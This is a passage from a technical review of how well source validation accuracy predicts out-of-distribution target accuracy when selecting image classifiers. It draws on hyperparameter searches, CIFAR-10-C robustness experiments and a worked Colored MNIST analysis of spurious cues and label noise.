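| FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1 | Satellite, wildlife and cell images | 3 | Rising line |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from several hospitals | 1 | Vertical line |

Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the rising line is not the typical case. This is true when counting pairs, since only about 70 of the 172 would have a rising line even if every PACS and VLCS pair did. But most of the vertical lines come from one task, SVIRO. When counting tasks, the rising line is the most common pattern, and is the usual result in five of the ten.

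Wenzel and colleagues reject the idea that the vertical lines appear because the source task is too easy. On an easy task, every network could score close to 100%, and source accuracy could not separate good networks from bad ones. But if that were the cause, they argue, the same architectures should do best on every target, and the order seemed largely random from one pair to the next.

### Choosing an architecture

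Their own averages suggest that the order is less random than that. For each architecture, Wenzel and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by source validation and averaged the resulting errors over all the pairs in a task. On SVIRO, rho between the nine architectures' average source and target errors is about 0.85, although the individual pairs mostly form vertical lines. Averaged over all ten tasks, the two rankings are almost identical, with a rho of 0.99:

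| Architecture | Source error (%) | Target error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1 | 36.4 |
| Swin | 11.1 | 37.1 |
| ViT-B | 12.4 | 38.4 |
| ResNet50 | 12.4 | 40.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| ResMLP | 13.4 | 41.3 |
| gMLP | 14.0 | 41.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2 | 42.5 |
| DenseNet169 | 14.5 | 44.3 |

This is compatible with an average rho of 0.49 within pairs. A network's target accuracy depends partly on its general quality and partly on how well its features suit that target. Averaging over many targets cancels much of the second part, so source accuracy is a much better guide to which architecture does well in general than to which network will do best on one target.

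Choosing an architecture by source error also added little target error on average. The architecture with the lowest average source error was DeiT in nine tasks and Swin in the tenth. Its average target error was the lowest of the nine architectures in five tasks and within one percentage point of the lowest in three more. It was 1.8 points above the lowest on Terra Incognita and 1.9 points above on Camelyon17, where the standard errors are larger than the gap. These are averages, so the gap on a single target could be much larger.

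PACS is another case where a weak correlation doesn't lead to a bad choice. DeiT is best on both source and target, so source validation picks the right architecture. But rho between the nine architectures' average source and target errors is only 0.34. For example, DenseNet169 beats gMLP by 0.9 points on the source and loses to it by 8.9 points on the target.

### Source error against other metrics

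Even where source error is a weak guide, dropping it only helps if another metric is better. Wenzel and colleagues compared it with several other metrics that researchers have proposed as signs of robustness. These included error on source images with artificial corruptions (17 types, such as noise or blur, at five strengths), error on adversarial versions of the source images, and *calibration error*, the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right.

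Many of these metrics improve because a network is more accurate. To test whether a metric adds information beyond source error, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line predicting target error from source error within each pair, then computed the rank correlation between the metric and the networks' distances from that line. This distance is similar to effective robustness.

| Metric | Rank correlation with target error | After adjusting for source error |
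|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.49 | None by construction |
| Error on corrupted source images | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Error on adversarial source images | Weaker than source error | Little or none |
| Calibration error on the source | Not predictive on average | Little |
| Error on other held-out domains | Stronger than source error | Substantial |

Error on corrupted images adds almost no information about the target beyond what source error already provides. Its unadjusted score is only 0.05 below that of source error, but its adjusted score is close to zero. The two errors have an average rank correlation of 0.68. Testing on corrupted images takes extra computation and gives a developer almost no help in choosing a model for natural shifts.

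The correlation between calibration and target accuracy changes sign between tasks. It was strongly positive on Terra Incognita and strongly negative on the satellite images of FMoW, so a developer without target labels cannot know which case applies. In every task, source error predicted target accuracy better than any other metric computed on source data, and how well it did so seemed to depend little on how much accuracy the networks lost on the target.

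The only clear improvement came from measuring a model's error on labelled data from a third domain. For a network fine-tuned on PACS sketches with photographs as the target, the additional data are paintings and cartoons. Wenzel and colleagues call this method the most reliable selection procedure they tested. They could test it only in the six tasks with more than two datasets, and a developer needs labelled data from such a domain to use it.

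ImageNet accuracy also helped somewhat, and was among the strongest predictors after adjusting for source error. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little, since the networks' scores on those versions lay almost exactly on a line with their ordinary ImageNet scores. The other datasets did not show this linear relationship, so a tight fit on ImageNet is poor evidence that source validation will predict performance on other datasets.

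### A factor that appears only on the target

Wenzel and colleagues also used *factor analysis*, a method for describing many correlated measurements with a few underlying variables. They made a table with one row per network trained on a full dataset and 16 columns of metrics from the source images, the corrupted source images and the target datasets. After standardizing the columns, they approximated each one as

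metricᵢ ≈ λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + λᵢ₃f₃ + λᵢ₄f₄,

where the factors f take one value per network and are shared by all the metrics, and the *loadings* λ give the weight of each factor in each metric.

The first factor loaded heavily on classification error for source, corrupted, adversarial and target images, which is why source error predicts target error at all. The second loaded almost only on the target metrics. The third mainly reflected calibration error, and the fourth mainly reflected how evenly a network treats different groups of images.

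The second factor is evidence against a single rising line that relates source error to target error for every network and dataset. With such a line, the two columns would be identical after standardization, so they would have the same loadings and no factor could appear in only one of them. The target-only factor is variation in target error that the source metrics cannot explain. The corrupted and adversarial errors contained almost none of it, which fits their low adjusted scores.

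However, this rules out only a single line shared by all datasets. The table combines networks from all 36 source datasets, so it has the same pooling problem as a correlation over all pairs. Suppose every network loses exactly 10 points on one pair and 40 on another. Each pair then has a perfect line, but two networks with 90% source accuracy, one from each pair, have target accuracies of 80% and 50%, a difference that source accuracy cannot explain. Such differences between pairs could by themselves produce a target-only factor. Miller and colleagues fitted a separate line to each pair, so the individual scatter plots that show no line are better evidence against their pattern being general.

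### Could a falling pattern have been missed?

Despite the mixed patterns, Wenzel and colleagues advise developers to maximize source accuracy, because higher source accuracy was not systematically associated with lower target accuracy in any of the pairs. Choosing the model with the highest source accuracy should on average be at least as good as choosing at random if target accuracy rises with source accuracy or is unrelated to it, but worse if target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. The advice therefore depends on such falling patterns being rare among the models a developer would consider.

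The preliminary selection of hyperparameters could have hidden such a pattern by narrowing the range of source accuracies. Suppose each extra point of source accuracy lowers target accuracy by one point, and other differences between networks add random scatter with a standard deviation of 3 points. If source accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is −5/√(25 + 9), or −0.86, and the decline is obvious on a plot. If only good settings remain and the standard deviation of source accuracy drops to 0.5 points, the correlation is −0.16 and the plot looks like a vertical line.

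The selection also removed particular kinds of network. If target accuracy peaks after a few passes and then declines while source accuracy keeps rising, the networks from before the peak would reveal the decline. The main study included no networks trained for only 3 passes or for 1,000. Wenzel and colleagues do not say whether "best performance" in the preliminary search meant source or target accuracy, but selecting on either would remove one end of a negative trend between the two. Selecting on source accuracy would tend to remove networks that do well on the target at the expense of the source, and selecting on target accuracy would tend to remove networks that do the reverse.

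This objection has limits. The preliminary search used photographs from VLCS and Office-Home and infographics from DomainNet, so results on SVIRO, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 did not affect which settings were kept. The remaining settings still differed tenfold in both learning rate and training length, and some networks failed to converge on some datasets. A steep fall across that range would probably have been visible, but a shallow one within a vertical line could easily have been missed, especially since the published correlations are averaged over tasks rather than listed for each pair.

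Other choices narrowed the pool of models further. The scatter plots leave out networks with only the final layer fine-tuned, although these sometimes did better on the target when training data were scarce. Every network was trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that optimizers without this adaptation had higher target accuracy on PACS and Office-Home. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that biased sampling of models hid cases where target accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, particularly on Camelyon17.

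The advice is reasonable for someone who has no labelled data from any other domain and is choosing among ordinary fine-tuned networks with sensible settings. It has much less support when the pool also includes briefly trained networks or methods designed to avoid spurious features, because the study did not test such pools.

The study also couldn't compare different pretraining of the same architecture, since each architecture came with only one set of pretrained weights. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared two public sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. They froze each network, trained a new final layer on each of nine datasets with different classes, such as aircraft and flowers, and measured the accuracy. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy but did better on the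 other datasets in only 37% of the comparisons. For one RegNet architecture, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.7% with the newer weights, while accuracy on aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%.

One rule favours weights that spread the images of each class over more directions in the network's feature space. It was right in 73% of the 126 comparisons for which it made a prediction, while ImageNet accuracy was right in about a third of them.

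The reversal is real, but it concerns a different quantity from target accuracy as defined here, because the new final layer is trained on labelled target images. When Chou and colleagues tested smaller networks on corrupted images with unchanged classes, source accuracy was their best predictor. When they fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, the two sets of weights reached similar accuracy, so the reversal may not affect networks fine-tuned in full.

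## Hyperparameter searches on image benchmarks

Wenzel and colleagues dropped most of the badly performing settings before their main experiment, so their study could not show how well source accuracy ranks the candidates in a wide hyperparameter search. Zaveri ran such a search while keeping the network and the training method the same. The network was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and Zaveri trained only its last block of layers and a new final layer.

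The 64 candidates differed in six hyperparameters: the final layer's learning rate, the ratio of the last block's learning rate to the final layer's, weight decay (the penalty on large weights), dropout (the share of features that training randomly switches off), label smoothing (how far training softens the labels), and the optimizer's momentum. The final layer's learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to about 0.003.

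VLCS and Office-Home have four domains each. Zaveri used each domain as the target once, with the other three as sources, which gives eight tasks. A candidate's source score was its accuracy on held-out source images, averaged over two training runs. Zaveri then retrained every candidate twice on all the source images and measured its accuracy on the target. All these accuracies are averages over classes.

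Spearman's rho between source and target accuracy averaged 0.806 on VLCS and 0.941 on Office-Home. Selection regret, the target accuracy lost by not picking the best candidate, averaged 0.943 points over the eight tasks. The best candidate beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the task, so selecting by source validation accuracy achieved most of the available improvement on average.

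Some of the remaining regret may be noise. On two other datasets, Zaveri measured how much target accuracy varies when only the training seed changes. The median standard deviation was 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO. Suppose five candidates tie for first place in true accuracy, and each measured accuracy is the average of two independent runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The highest of the five measurements would then, on average, be about 1 point above that of a candidate picked at random. The developer who picked that candidate would measure about 1 point of regret, even though all five are equally accurate.

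Searching harder for source accuracy caused no visible overfitting to the source either. In an earlier experiment on PACS, Zaveri compared random search with particle swarm optimization, in which later candidates move towards settings that have already scored well. Each search tried 100 candidates. Particle swarm optimization reached slightly higher source accuracy (94.4% against 94.2%) and slightly higher average target accuracy (73.5% against 73.0%). The target difference is much smaller than the variation between repetitions, so it is not evidence of a benefit.

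### Choosing among the best few

Zaveri also tried two scores based on *leave-one-domain-out* validation, which imitates the move to a new domain. It trains a model on all the source domains except one, tests it on the omitted domain, and repeats this for each source domain. The first score is the average of the resulting accuracies. The second subtracts their standard deviation from that average, which penalizes settings that do well on some domains and badly on others.

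| Score | Rho on VLCS | Rho on Office-Home | Mean regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Leave-one-domain-out average | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 |
| The same, minus the standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 |

Subtracting the standard deviation lowered rho on both datasets but cut the regret almost in half. Comparing the two leave-one-domain-out scores by their correlation over the whole pool would therefore have favored the one that led to worse model choices. As in the six-model pool, the order of the weaker candidates can largely determine the correlation without affecting which model is chosen.

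The regret figures are less certain than the correlations because they depend on a single choice in each of eight tasks. One choice that loses 8 points raises mean regret by 1 point.

Zaveri then tested whether a second score could improve the choice among the candidates with the highest source accuracy. The rule kept the top 16 and picked the one with the best leave-one-domain-out average minus standard deviation. Zaveri fixed this rule before training anything on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, then compared its choices with those of plain source validation on the two datasets' 14 target domains.

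The rule beat source validation on five targets and lost on nine. With the two datasets weighted equally, it gained 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. Its largest gain was 2.7 points, at a camera location, and its largest loss was 4.3 points, on a car model. Choosing with the extra score also took nearly three times as many training runs.

The rule did worse when it picked candidates with lower source accuracy. On eight targets, it picked a candidate ranked between second and eighth by source accuracy, and it won on five of them. On the other six, it picked a candidate ranked between ninth and sixteenth, and it lost on all of them. Source accuracy was apparently still informative within the top quarter of the pool. Zaveri noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

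Even these wins and losses depend partly on the seed. Zaveri trained each chosen configuration with five seeds and compared a similar 16-candidate rule with source validation under each seed. In 11 of the 14 tasks, the rule's choice did better than source validation's with some seeds and worse with others.

Only the eight VLCS and Office-Home tasks have target accuracies for all 64 candidates, so the correlations come from two datasets and one network. Training was also short, with 200 weight updates per run, or about two or three passes through the training images. A network trained with a very low learning rate hardly changes in that time, so it will probably do badly on both source and target. Such candidates are easy to rank, and longer training might have left fewer of them.

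### Runs with nearly the same settings

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, were much more pessimistic, concluding that source validation is not a reliable way to choose among independently trained models. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on PACS and Terra Incognita, with six independent runs for each target domain. At regular points during training, they ranked the six networks by source accuracy and by target accuracy, and found that the rank correlations were not consistently close to 1. Averaging each network's weights over the course of training did not make source accuracy reliable for choosing among networks, although it usually made it a much better guide to when to stop a single run.

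The two studies searched very different ranges:

| | Zaveri | Arpit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | VLCS, Office-Home | PACS, Terra Incognita |
| Candidates per target | 64 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | Same for all candidates | 32 |
| Weight decay | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.000001 to 0.0001 |
| Dropout | 0 to 0.6 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Also varied | Relative learning rate of the last block, label smoothing, momentum | Random seed, split of the source images |

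The two studies probably disagree because the six runs of Arpit and colleagues were too similar for source accuracy to separate them, though neither study tested this. A learning rate far too low leaves a network half-trained, and one far too high can destroy its pretrained features. Either mistake lowers both source and target accuracy, so including such runs raises the correlation. Arpit and colleagues fixed the learning rate at a sensible value, so much of the difference between their runs probably came from the random seed.

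Zaveri's figure for Terra Incognita, a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, indicates the size of this effect. With that much noise, a perfect predictor of each setting's average target accuracy would have a correlation of only 0.21 with single-run accuracy if those averages had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correlation would be 0.91 if the averages had a standard deviation of 5 points.

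Six runs are also too few to measure a rank correlation well. If the true correlation were 0.8, samples of six would commonly give anything from about 0 to 0.98. Each run held out a different random part of the source images for validation. On PACS, that part contains about 1,500 images, so an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. This error may be as large as the real differences between the runs.

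The datasets could also explain the disagreement. Wenzel and colleagues found that source accuracy had little relation to target accuracy on Terra Incognita, and that source accuracy on PACS was sometimes nearly the same for all networks. Recomputing rho for only those of Zaveri's candidates with similar learning rates would test the effect of pool spread. If rho stayed near 0.9, the spread in learning rates would not explain the disagreement.

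### Five optimizers and wide ranges

*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* helps separate the two explanations because it covers PACS and Terra Incognita with the same ResNet-50 but a much wider search. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 and weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01. It tried at least 200 settings for each of five optimizers on each of these two datasets, and more than 20,000 models in total.

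With this wider range, source and target accuracy rose together on both datasets. This supports the idea that the narrow search contributed to the poor correlations Arpit and colleagues found. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study used only one target domain per dataset (art paintings for PACS and one camera location for Terra Incognita), and source accuracy can still rank the best models poorly when it correlates with target accuracy overall.

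The study plotted the accuracies on the probit scale and found three shapes:

- On PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, the plot curves upwards. An improvement in source accuracy brings a larger improvement on the target when source accuracy is already high.
- On DomainNet, the plot is roughly a straight line, as in the experiments of Miller and colleagues.
- On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, the plot flattens. Further improvements in source accuracy bring almost nothing on the target.

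If target accuracy rises smoothly with source accuracy, the two rank models identically whatever the shape of the curve, but the shape affects how much target accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong model. Where the curve is steep, two leading candidates can differ by several points on the target even though their source accuracies are within measurement error. Final tuning is then worthwhile, but the source data may be too noisy to guide it. Choosing the wrong candidate loses little target accuracy where the curve is flat, provided that both candidates lie close to the curve.

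The study's search method may have affected these shapes. It used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. The search tried to increase source accuracy, so settings that sacrifice source accuracy for target accuracy would have been less likely to enter the pool, for much the same reason as in the preliminary search of Wenzel and colleagues.

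Models with similar source accuracy differed in target accuracy depending on the optimizer. The study sorted models into ten bins by source accuracy and, within each bin, compared Adam, the usual choice in this field, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Momentum SGD carries over part of each step into the next and, unlike Adam, applies one learning rate to all the weights. Among models with high source accuracy, those trained with momentum SGD had higher target accuracy than those trained with Adam in 11 of 12 tasks.

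In the Backgrounds Challenge, networks learn from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the target images show the same objects with backgrounds cut from other photographs. Momentum SGD and Adam reached the same highest source accuracy, but the best target accuracy was 80.1% with momentum SGD and 77.9% with Adam. The ten best models averaged 79.0% and 75.6%, respectively. A developer choosing among all the runs by source accuracy would have had no reason to prefer momentum SGD.

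This resembles the comparison between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet models, where the two groups lie on different lines. Zaveri's 64 candidates all used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so they were not split this way. That may be another reason source accuracy ranked them so well.

### When clean images hide the benefit

The largest regret among these searches comes from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial corruptions. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images. They kept the architecture, the learning rate and the length of training the same, and varied the use and strength of five techniques:

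- adding random noise to the training images;
- Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels;
- adversarial training, which changes each training image slightly in a way that increases the network's loss;
- label smoothing;
- reweighting, which gives more or less weight to the examples with the highest loss.

Each technique could be on or off, giving 32 combinations, and each combination with at least one technique had several strength settings. The 19 types of corruption fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital changes such as heavy compression. Hanselle and colleagues chose a candidate in three ways. The first was source validation on clean images. The second used images with corruptions from the three groups other than the target group. The third used images from the target group, separate from those in the final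 test, and so approximates the best available choice.

The error rates below, in per cent, are averages over three repetitions of the experiment with different seeds:

| Target group | Clean images | Other three groups | Target group itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| Blur | 23.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Weather | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Digital | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

On noisy images, selecting by source validation gave candidates with error rates of 49%, 36% and 49% in the three repetitions, although a candidate with an error rate of about 14% was available each time. The average regret was about 31 points, compared with 3 to 4 points on the weather and digital groups. Variation between seeds cannot explain a gap this large. When Hanselle and colleagues retrained six of the combinations with five seeds each, the error averaged over all corruptions had a standard deviation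 of at most 0.4 points.

Adversarial training mattered more than any other technique for performance on corrupted images, but it made almost no difference on clean validation images. Hanselle and colleagues list all 32 combinations of techniques, each at the strengths that gave the lowest loss on clean validation images. Averaged over all types of corruption, the 16 combinations with adversarial training had error rates between 15.7% and 20.8%. The 16 without it had error rates between 22.8% and 25.1%, so the worst combination with adversarial training was better than the best one without it. On clean validation images, both groups had an average loss of about 0.188.

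Ranking the 32 combinations by clean loss was no more informative. In the published figures, the rho between clean loss and error on corrupted images is −0.19, which is close enough to zero that it could be due to chance. This comparison uses loss rather than accuracy and includes only one strength setting per combination, but it is consistent with the poor choices made using source validation.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Clean validation images don't contain these changes, so sensitivity to them doesn't lower a network's validation accuracy. The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues predicts the same for noise of equal strength in every direction.

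When Hanselle and colleagues tried each technique alone, they found that strong settings reduced accuracy on clean validation data overall. They used these trials to set the range of strengths for the main search, so clean images had already influenced the pool of candidates before they used source validation to select one. Stronger settings might have lowered the best error on noisy images below 14%, but the experiment could not test this.

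Adding combinations of techniques to the pool lowered the error of the best available candidates more than the error of those chosen by source validation. When the pool contained only ordinary training and the five single techniques, the chosen candidates had an average error of 24.4% over the four groups, and the best available candidates averaged 14.0%. With all the combinations in the pool, these figures fell to 24.0% and 12.2%, so the regret grew from 10.4 to 11.8 points.

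Deciding in advance to use adversarial training alone, and using clean images only to set its strength, would have given an average error of 19.5%, lower than letting source validation choose from the full pool. However, this decision requires some knowledge of the target, because adversarial training reduced error on 15 of the 19 corruption types but raised it by 2.6 points on fog and by 6.2 points on images with altered contrast.

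Validation on other corruptions needed less specific knowledge and did better than clean validation in 10 of the 12 comparisons (four groups in three repetitions). The exceptions were the weather and digital groups in one repetition, where clean validation was better by 0.1 and 1.1 points. On noise, validating on the other corruptions removed about three quarters of the regret, but the error was still 21.5% because blur, weather and digital changes are an imperfect substitute for noise.

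Hanselle and colleagues also found that training length can change which settings look best. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, the rankings of settings after 20 and 180 passes through the training data had a rho of −0.8. Networks trained with more restrictive settings learn more slowly at first but do better later, when other networks begin to memorize the wrong labels. Zaveri's runs stopped after two or three passes, so the settings that came out best there may not be best for longer training.

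## Colored MNIST: a ranking reversed by a misleading cue

In the hyperparameter searches on image benchmarks, source accuracy was at worst nearly unrelated to target accuracy. On Colored MNIST the two are negatively related, so the candidate with the highest source accuracy can be the worst on the target. The dataset is artificial, and simple enough that a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out when the ranking reverses.

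In Colored MNIST, handwritten digits from 0 to 4 have label 1 and digits from 5 to 9 have label 0, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each digit is red or green, and its colour depends on the label after flipping. Colour agrees with the label (say, red for 1 and green for 0) in 90% of examples in one source domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of target examples. The relation between shape and label is the same in all three domains.

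### Following shape or following colour

A model that reads shapes perfectly recovers the original labels, so it scores 75% on both source and target. A model that looks only at colour scores 85% on the source, the average of 90% and 80%, and 10% on the target. Now suppose a model follows colour on a random share a of the examples and shape on the rest. Then, in per cent,

source accuracy = 75 + 10a

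target accuracy = 75 − 65a.

If only 5% of the labels are wrong, shape alone scores 95% and the formulas become 95 − 10a and 95 − 85a.

| Share following colour | Source, 25% noise | Target, 25% noise | Source, 5% noise | Target, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 77 | 62 | 93 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 42.5 | 90 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 85 | 10 | 85 | 10 |

With 25% label noise, accuracy on the target falls by 6.5 points for every point gained on the source. Spearman's rho is −1, and the model with the highest source validation accuracy uses only colour, so selecting it gives a regret of 65 points. With 5% noise, rho is +1 and the regret is zero. Colour is equally misleading in both versions, but shape predicts the source labels better when fewer of them are wrong.

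For n% label noise, source accuracy is (100 − n) + (n − 15)a, so the ranking by source accuracy reverses at 15% noise. At exactly 15%, all the models score 85% on the source while their target accuracies range from 10% to 85%, which is a clear case of underspecification.

In the 25% version, no combination of shape and colour can raise source accuracy above 85%. When the two disagree on a source example, colour is right about 1.9 times as often as shape (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75), so the most accurate source model always follows colour.

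### The condition for a reversal

A misleading cue reverses the ranking only if it adds source accuracy beyond what the stable features give, meaning those whose relation to the label does not change. The cue can do this even if it is less accurate overall than the stable features. Suppose shape gives the right label for 99% of the clearly written digits, which make up 90% of the data, and for 50% of the rest. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on the source and 10% on the target, as before.

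- A model that uses only shape scores 94.1% on both source and target.
- A model that uses colour for the unclear digits alone scores 97.6% on the source and 90.1% on the target.
- A model that uses only colour scores 85% and 10%.

Source validation accuracy correctly ranks the third model last but wrongly ranks the second above the first. Rho over the three models is still +0.5.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the candidates must also differ in how much they use the cue. Differences in general skill push rho up instead. For example, a half-trained network that ignores colour and has 60% accuracy on both source and target would rank below the shape model on both. Adding it to the models with a = 0, 0.5 and 1 raises rho from −1 to −0.8 and leaves the regret at 65 points.

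A recent experiment fits the low-noise case. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, used a variant of Colored MNIST on which a model given only grey images scored 93% on the target. Label noise in this variant must have been about 7% or less, since no model can predict random errors. ERM on the coloured images scored 90% with 2,000 training examples, whereas in the standard version it scores about 10% on the difficult target.

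### Only one of the three targets is misleading

Benchmarks usually let each of the three domains serve as the target in turn, which hides part of the effect. When the target is the domain with 90% agreement, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one source domain and 10% in the other, or 45% on average. Even a model that predicts the opposite of what colour indicates is right only 55% of the time on the source data, so shape is the better predictor. When the target is the domain with 80% agreement, colour is useless on the source data because it agrees with the label 50% of the time on average.

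A model with the best possible source accuracy would therefore score 75%, 75% and 10% on the three targets, an average of 53.3%. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) report 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0% for ERM, an average of 51.5%. Under source validation, none of the 14 methods they ran for comparison, including invariant risk minimization, scored above 10.5% on the worst target.

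Larger pretrained networks do not solve this. Li and colleagues trained a new final layer on the large version of CLIP and reached an average accuracy of 98.4% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. On Colored MNIST the average was 52.5%, only one point above ERM. Better features can bring a model closer to 53.3%, but to exceed that average it has to give up source accuracy on the split where colour is misleading.

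### Penalizing features that vary between domains

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, plotted source validation accuracy against target accuracy for trained networks on Colored MNIST and found a negative relation, as the arithmetic predicts. They propose choosing the model with the highest value of

validation accuracy − r₀ × V,

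where V measures how much the model's features vary between the source domains. For each feature, they compare its distribution in two domains among examples with the same label. The distance between the distributions is half the total absolute difference between them. They take the largest distance over all labels and pairs of domains, then average over the features.

On Colored MNIST, shape has a variation of 0 because its relation to the label is the same in every domain. Colour has a variation of 0.1 between the two source domains, since it agrees with the label for 90% of images in one and 80% in the other. Between the 90% domain and the target, the variation is 0.8, so a small variation between source domains can be a sign of one eight times larger in the target.

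The weight r₀ determines whether the penalty on V is large enough to offset colour's advantage in validation accuracy. Ye, Xie and colleagues set it to the standard deviation of validation accuracy divided by the standard deviation of V, using only models within 10 points of the best validation accuracy. In the idealized pool, with each model's prediction as its only feature, V is 0.1a and the rule sets r₀ to 100 points. The penalty is then 10a, which exactly cancels the 10a that colour adds to source accuracy, so every model scores 75 and the score no longer distinguishes colour models from shape models. If the values of a are spread evenly from 0 to 1, picking at random gives an average target accuracy of 42.5%, much better than the colour model's 10% but far below the shape model's 75%. A larger weight would select the shape model.

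They tested the criterion on three ordinary image benchmarks. For each target domain, they trained 200 ResNet-50 networks with ERM and four domain generalization methods, then compared the target accuracy of the models that the two rules chose:

| Dataset | Source validation | Accuracy minus variation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91 | 86.57 | 1.66 |
| Office-Home | 67.09 | 68.09 | 1.00 |
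| VLCS | 75.69 | 76.32 | 0.63 |

The criterion did better on nine of the twelve targets and worse on one, and it picked an equally accurate model on the other two. More than half of the total gain came from two targets, the art images in PACS (3.5 points) and in Office-Home (3.9 points). Most of the other gains were smaller than the seed-to-seed variation that Zaveri measured on similar benchmarks, so the evidence for a general improvement is modest. PACS and Office-Home have almost no correlation shift, so these results provide little evidence about how the criterion performs when a cue reverses the ranking.

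The criterion needs source domains in which colour relates to the label differently. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of examples in both source domains, V would be zero for colour and the criterion would reduce to source validation. Ye, Xie and colleagues give an extreme example in which every source image with label 0 has a red background and every one with label 1 has a blue background. The training data then do not determine whether the task is to recognize digits or colours. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed data, no amount of data identifies the stable features if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every source domain.

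### Balancing the validation images

Li and colleagues changed the validation set instead of the formula. They first trained a network to predict an example's source domain from its image and label. The network has to rely on features whose relation to the label differs between domains, which on Colored MNIST means colour. They then paired each validation image with another that was similar in those features but had a different label. A red digit labelled 1 is paired with a red digit labelled 0, so colour no longer predicts the label.

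On a balanced set, colour predicts the label correctly half the time, so a model's score is 75 − 25a. This score ranks the models in the same order as target accuracy, even though all the validation images come from the source domains.

With training unchanged, balanced validation raised ERM's accuracy on the misleading target from 10.0% to 30.7%. VREx, a method that penalizes differences in loss between the training domains, improved from 10.2% to 49.9%. These gains are strong evidence that selecting models by source validation had missed better ones. But 30.7% is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so ERM had apparently produced few models that relied mainly on shape. When Li and colleagues also balanced the training images, ERM reached 69.7%, so better training added 39 points to the roughly 21 gained from better selection.

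Balancing also helped on celebrity photographs chosen so that wearing a hat was a misleading cue for having no beard. With balancing, ERM's accuracy on the hardest target rose from 16.8% to 37.4%. Like the variation criterion, balancing depends on source domains that differ in how the cue relates to the label.

### Memorizing wrong labels

Label noise can also reverse the ranking because of how a network fits the wrong labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained small networks on Colored MNIST until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The target data had no label noise and a weaker link between colour and label. Source and target accuracy were positively related at the two lower noise levels and negatively related at the two higher ones.

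The colour arithmetic alone could explain this result, since label noise makes shape less predictive of the label in the source data. An experiment on satellite images separates the explanations somewhat better. Sanyal and colleagues used a version of FMoW in which the region of the world is a spurious cue for the label, and trained more than 400 networks that varied in architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay. The target was the original FMoW test set.

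| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Perfect | Positive |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than without noise |

The spurious cue alone did not reverse the ranking, and neither did the noise when the networks had not memorized it, which suggests that memorization matters. However, the networks in the last row included some that were narrower, more strongly regularized or stopped early in training. The networks in that row may therefore have differed more in general skill, which by itself raises the correlation.

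Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. A classifier cannot fit wrong labels using the features that determine the right ones, so it gives weight to accidental patterns in the nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on the source distribution but reduce accuracy when the nuisance features shift.

Their theorem makes this precise for a linear classifier with weights w. Let m be the number of nuisance features it uses, each with a weight between τ and M in absolute value. The shift adds a random amount to each of them, with mean νᵢ and spread at most σ, and leaves the relevant features alone. Suppose also that the shift tends to push against the weights, so that −Σ wᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ |wᵢ|, and that no example has a positive score above C, where C ≤ mτγ. Then the shift turns any given positive score into a negative or zero one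 with probability at least

1 − exp( −m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²) ).

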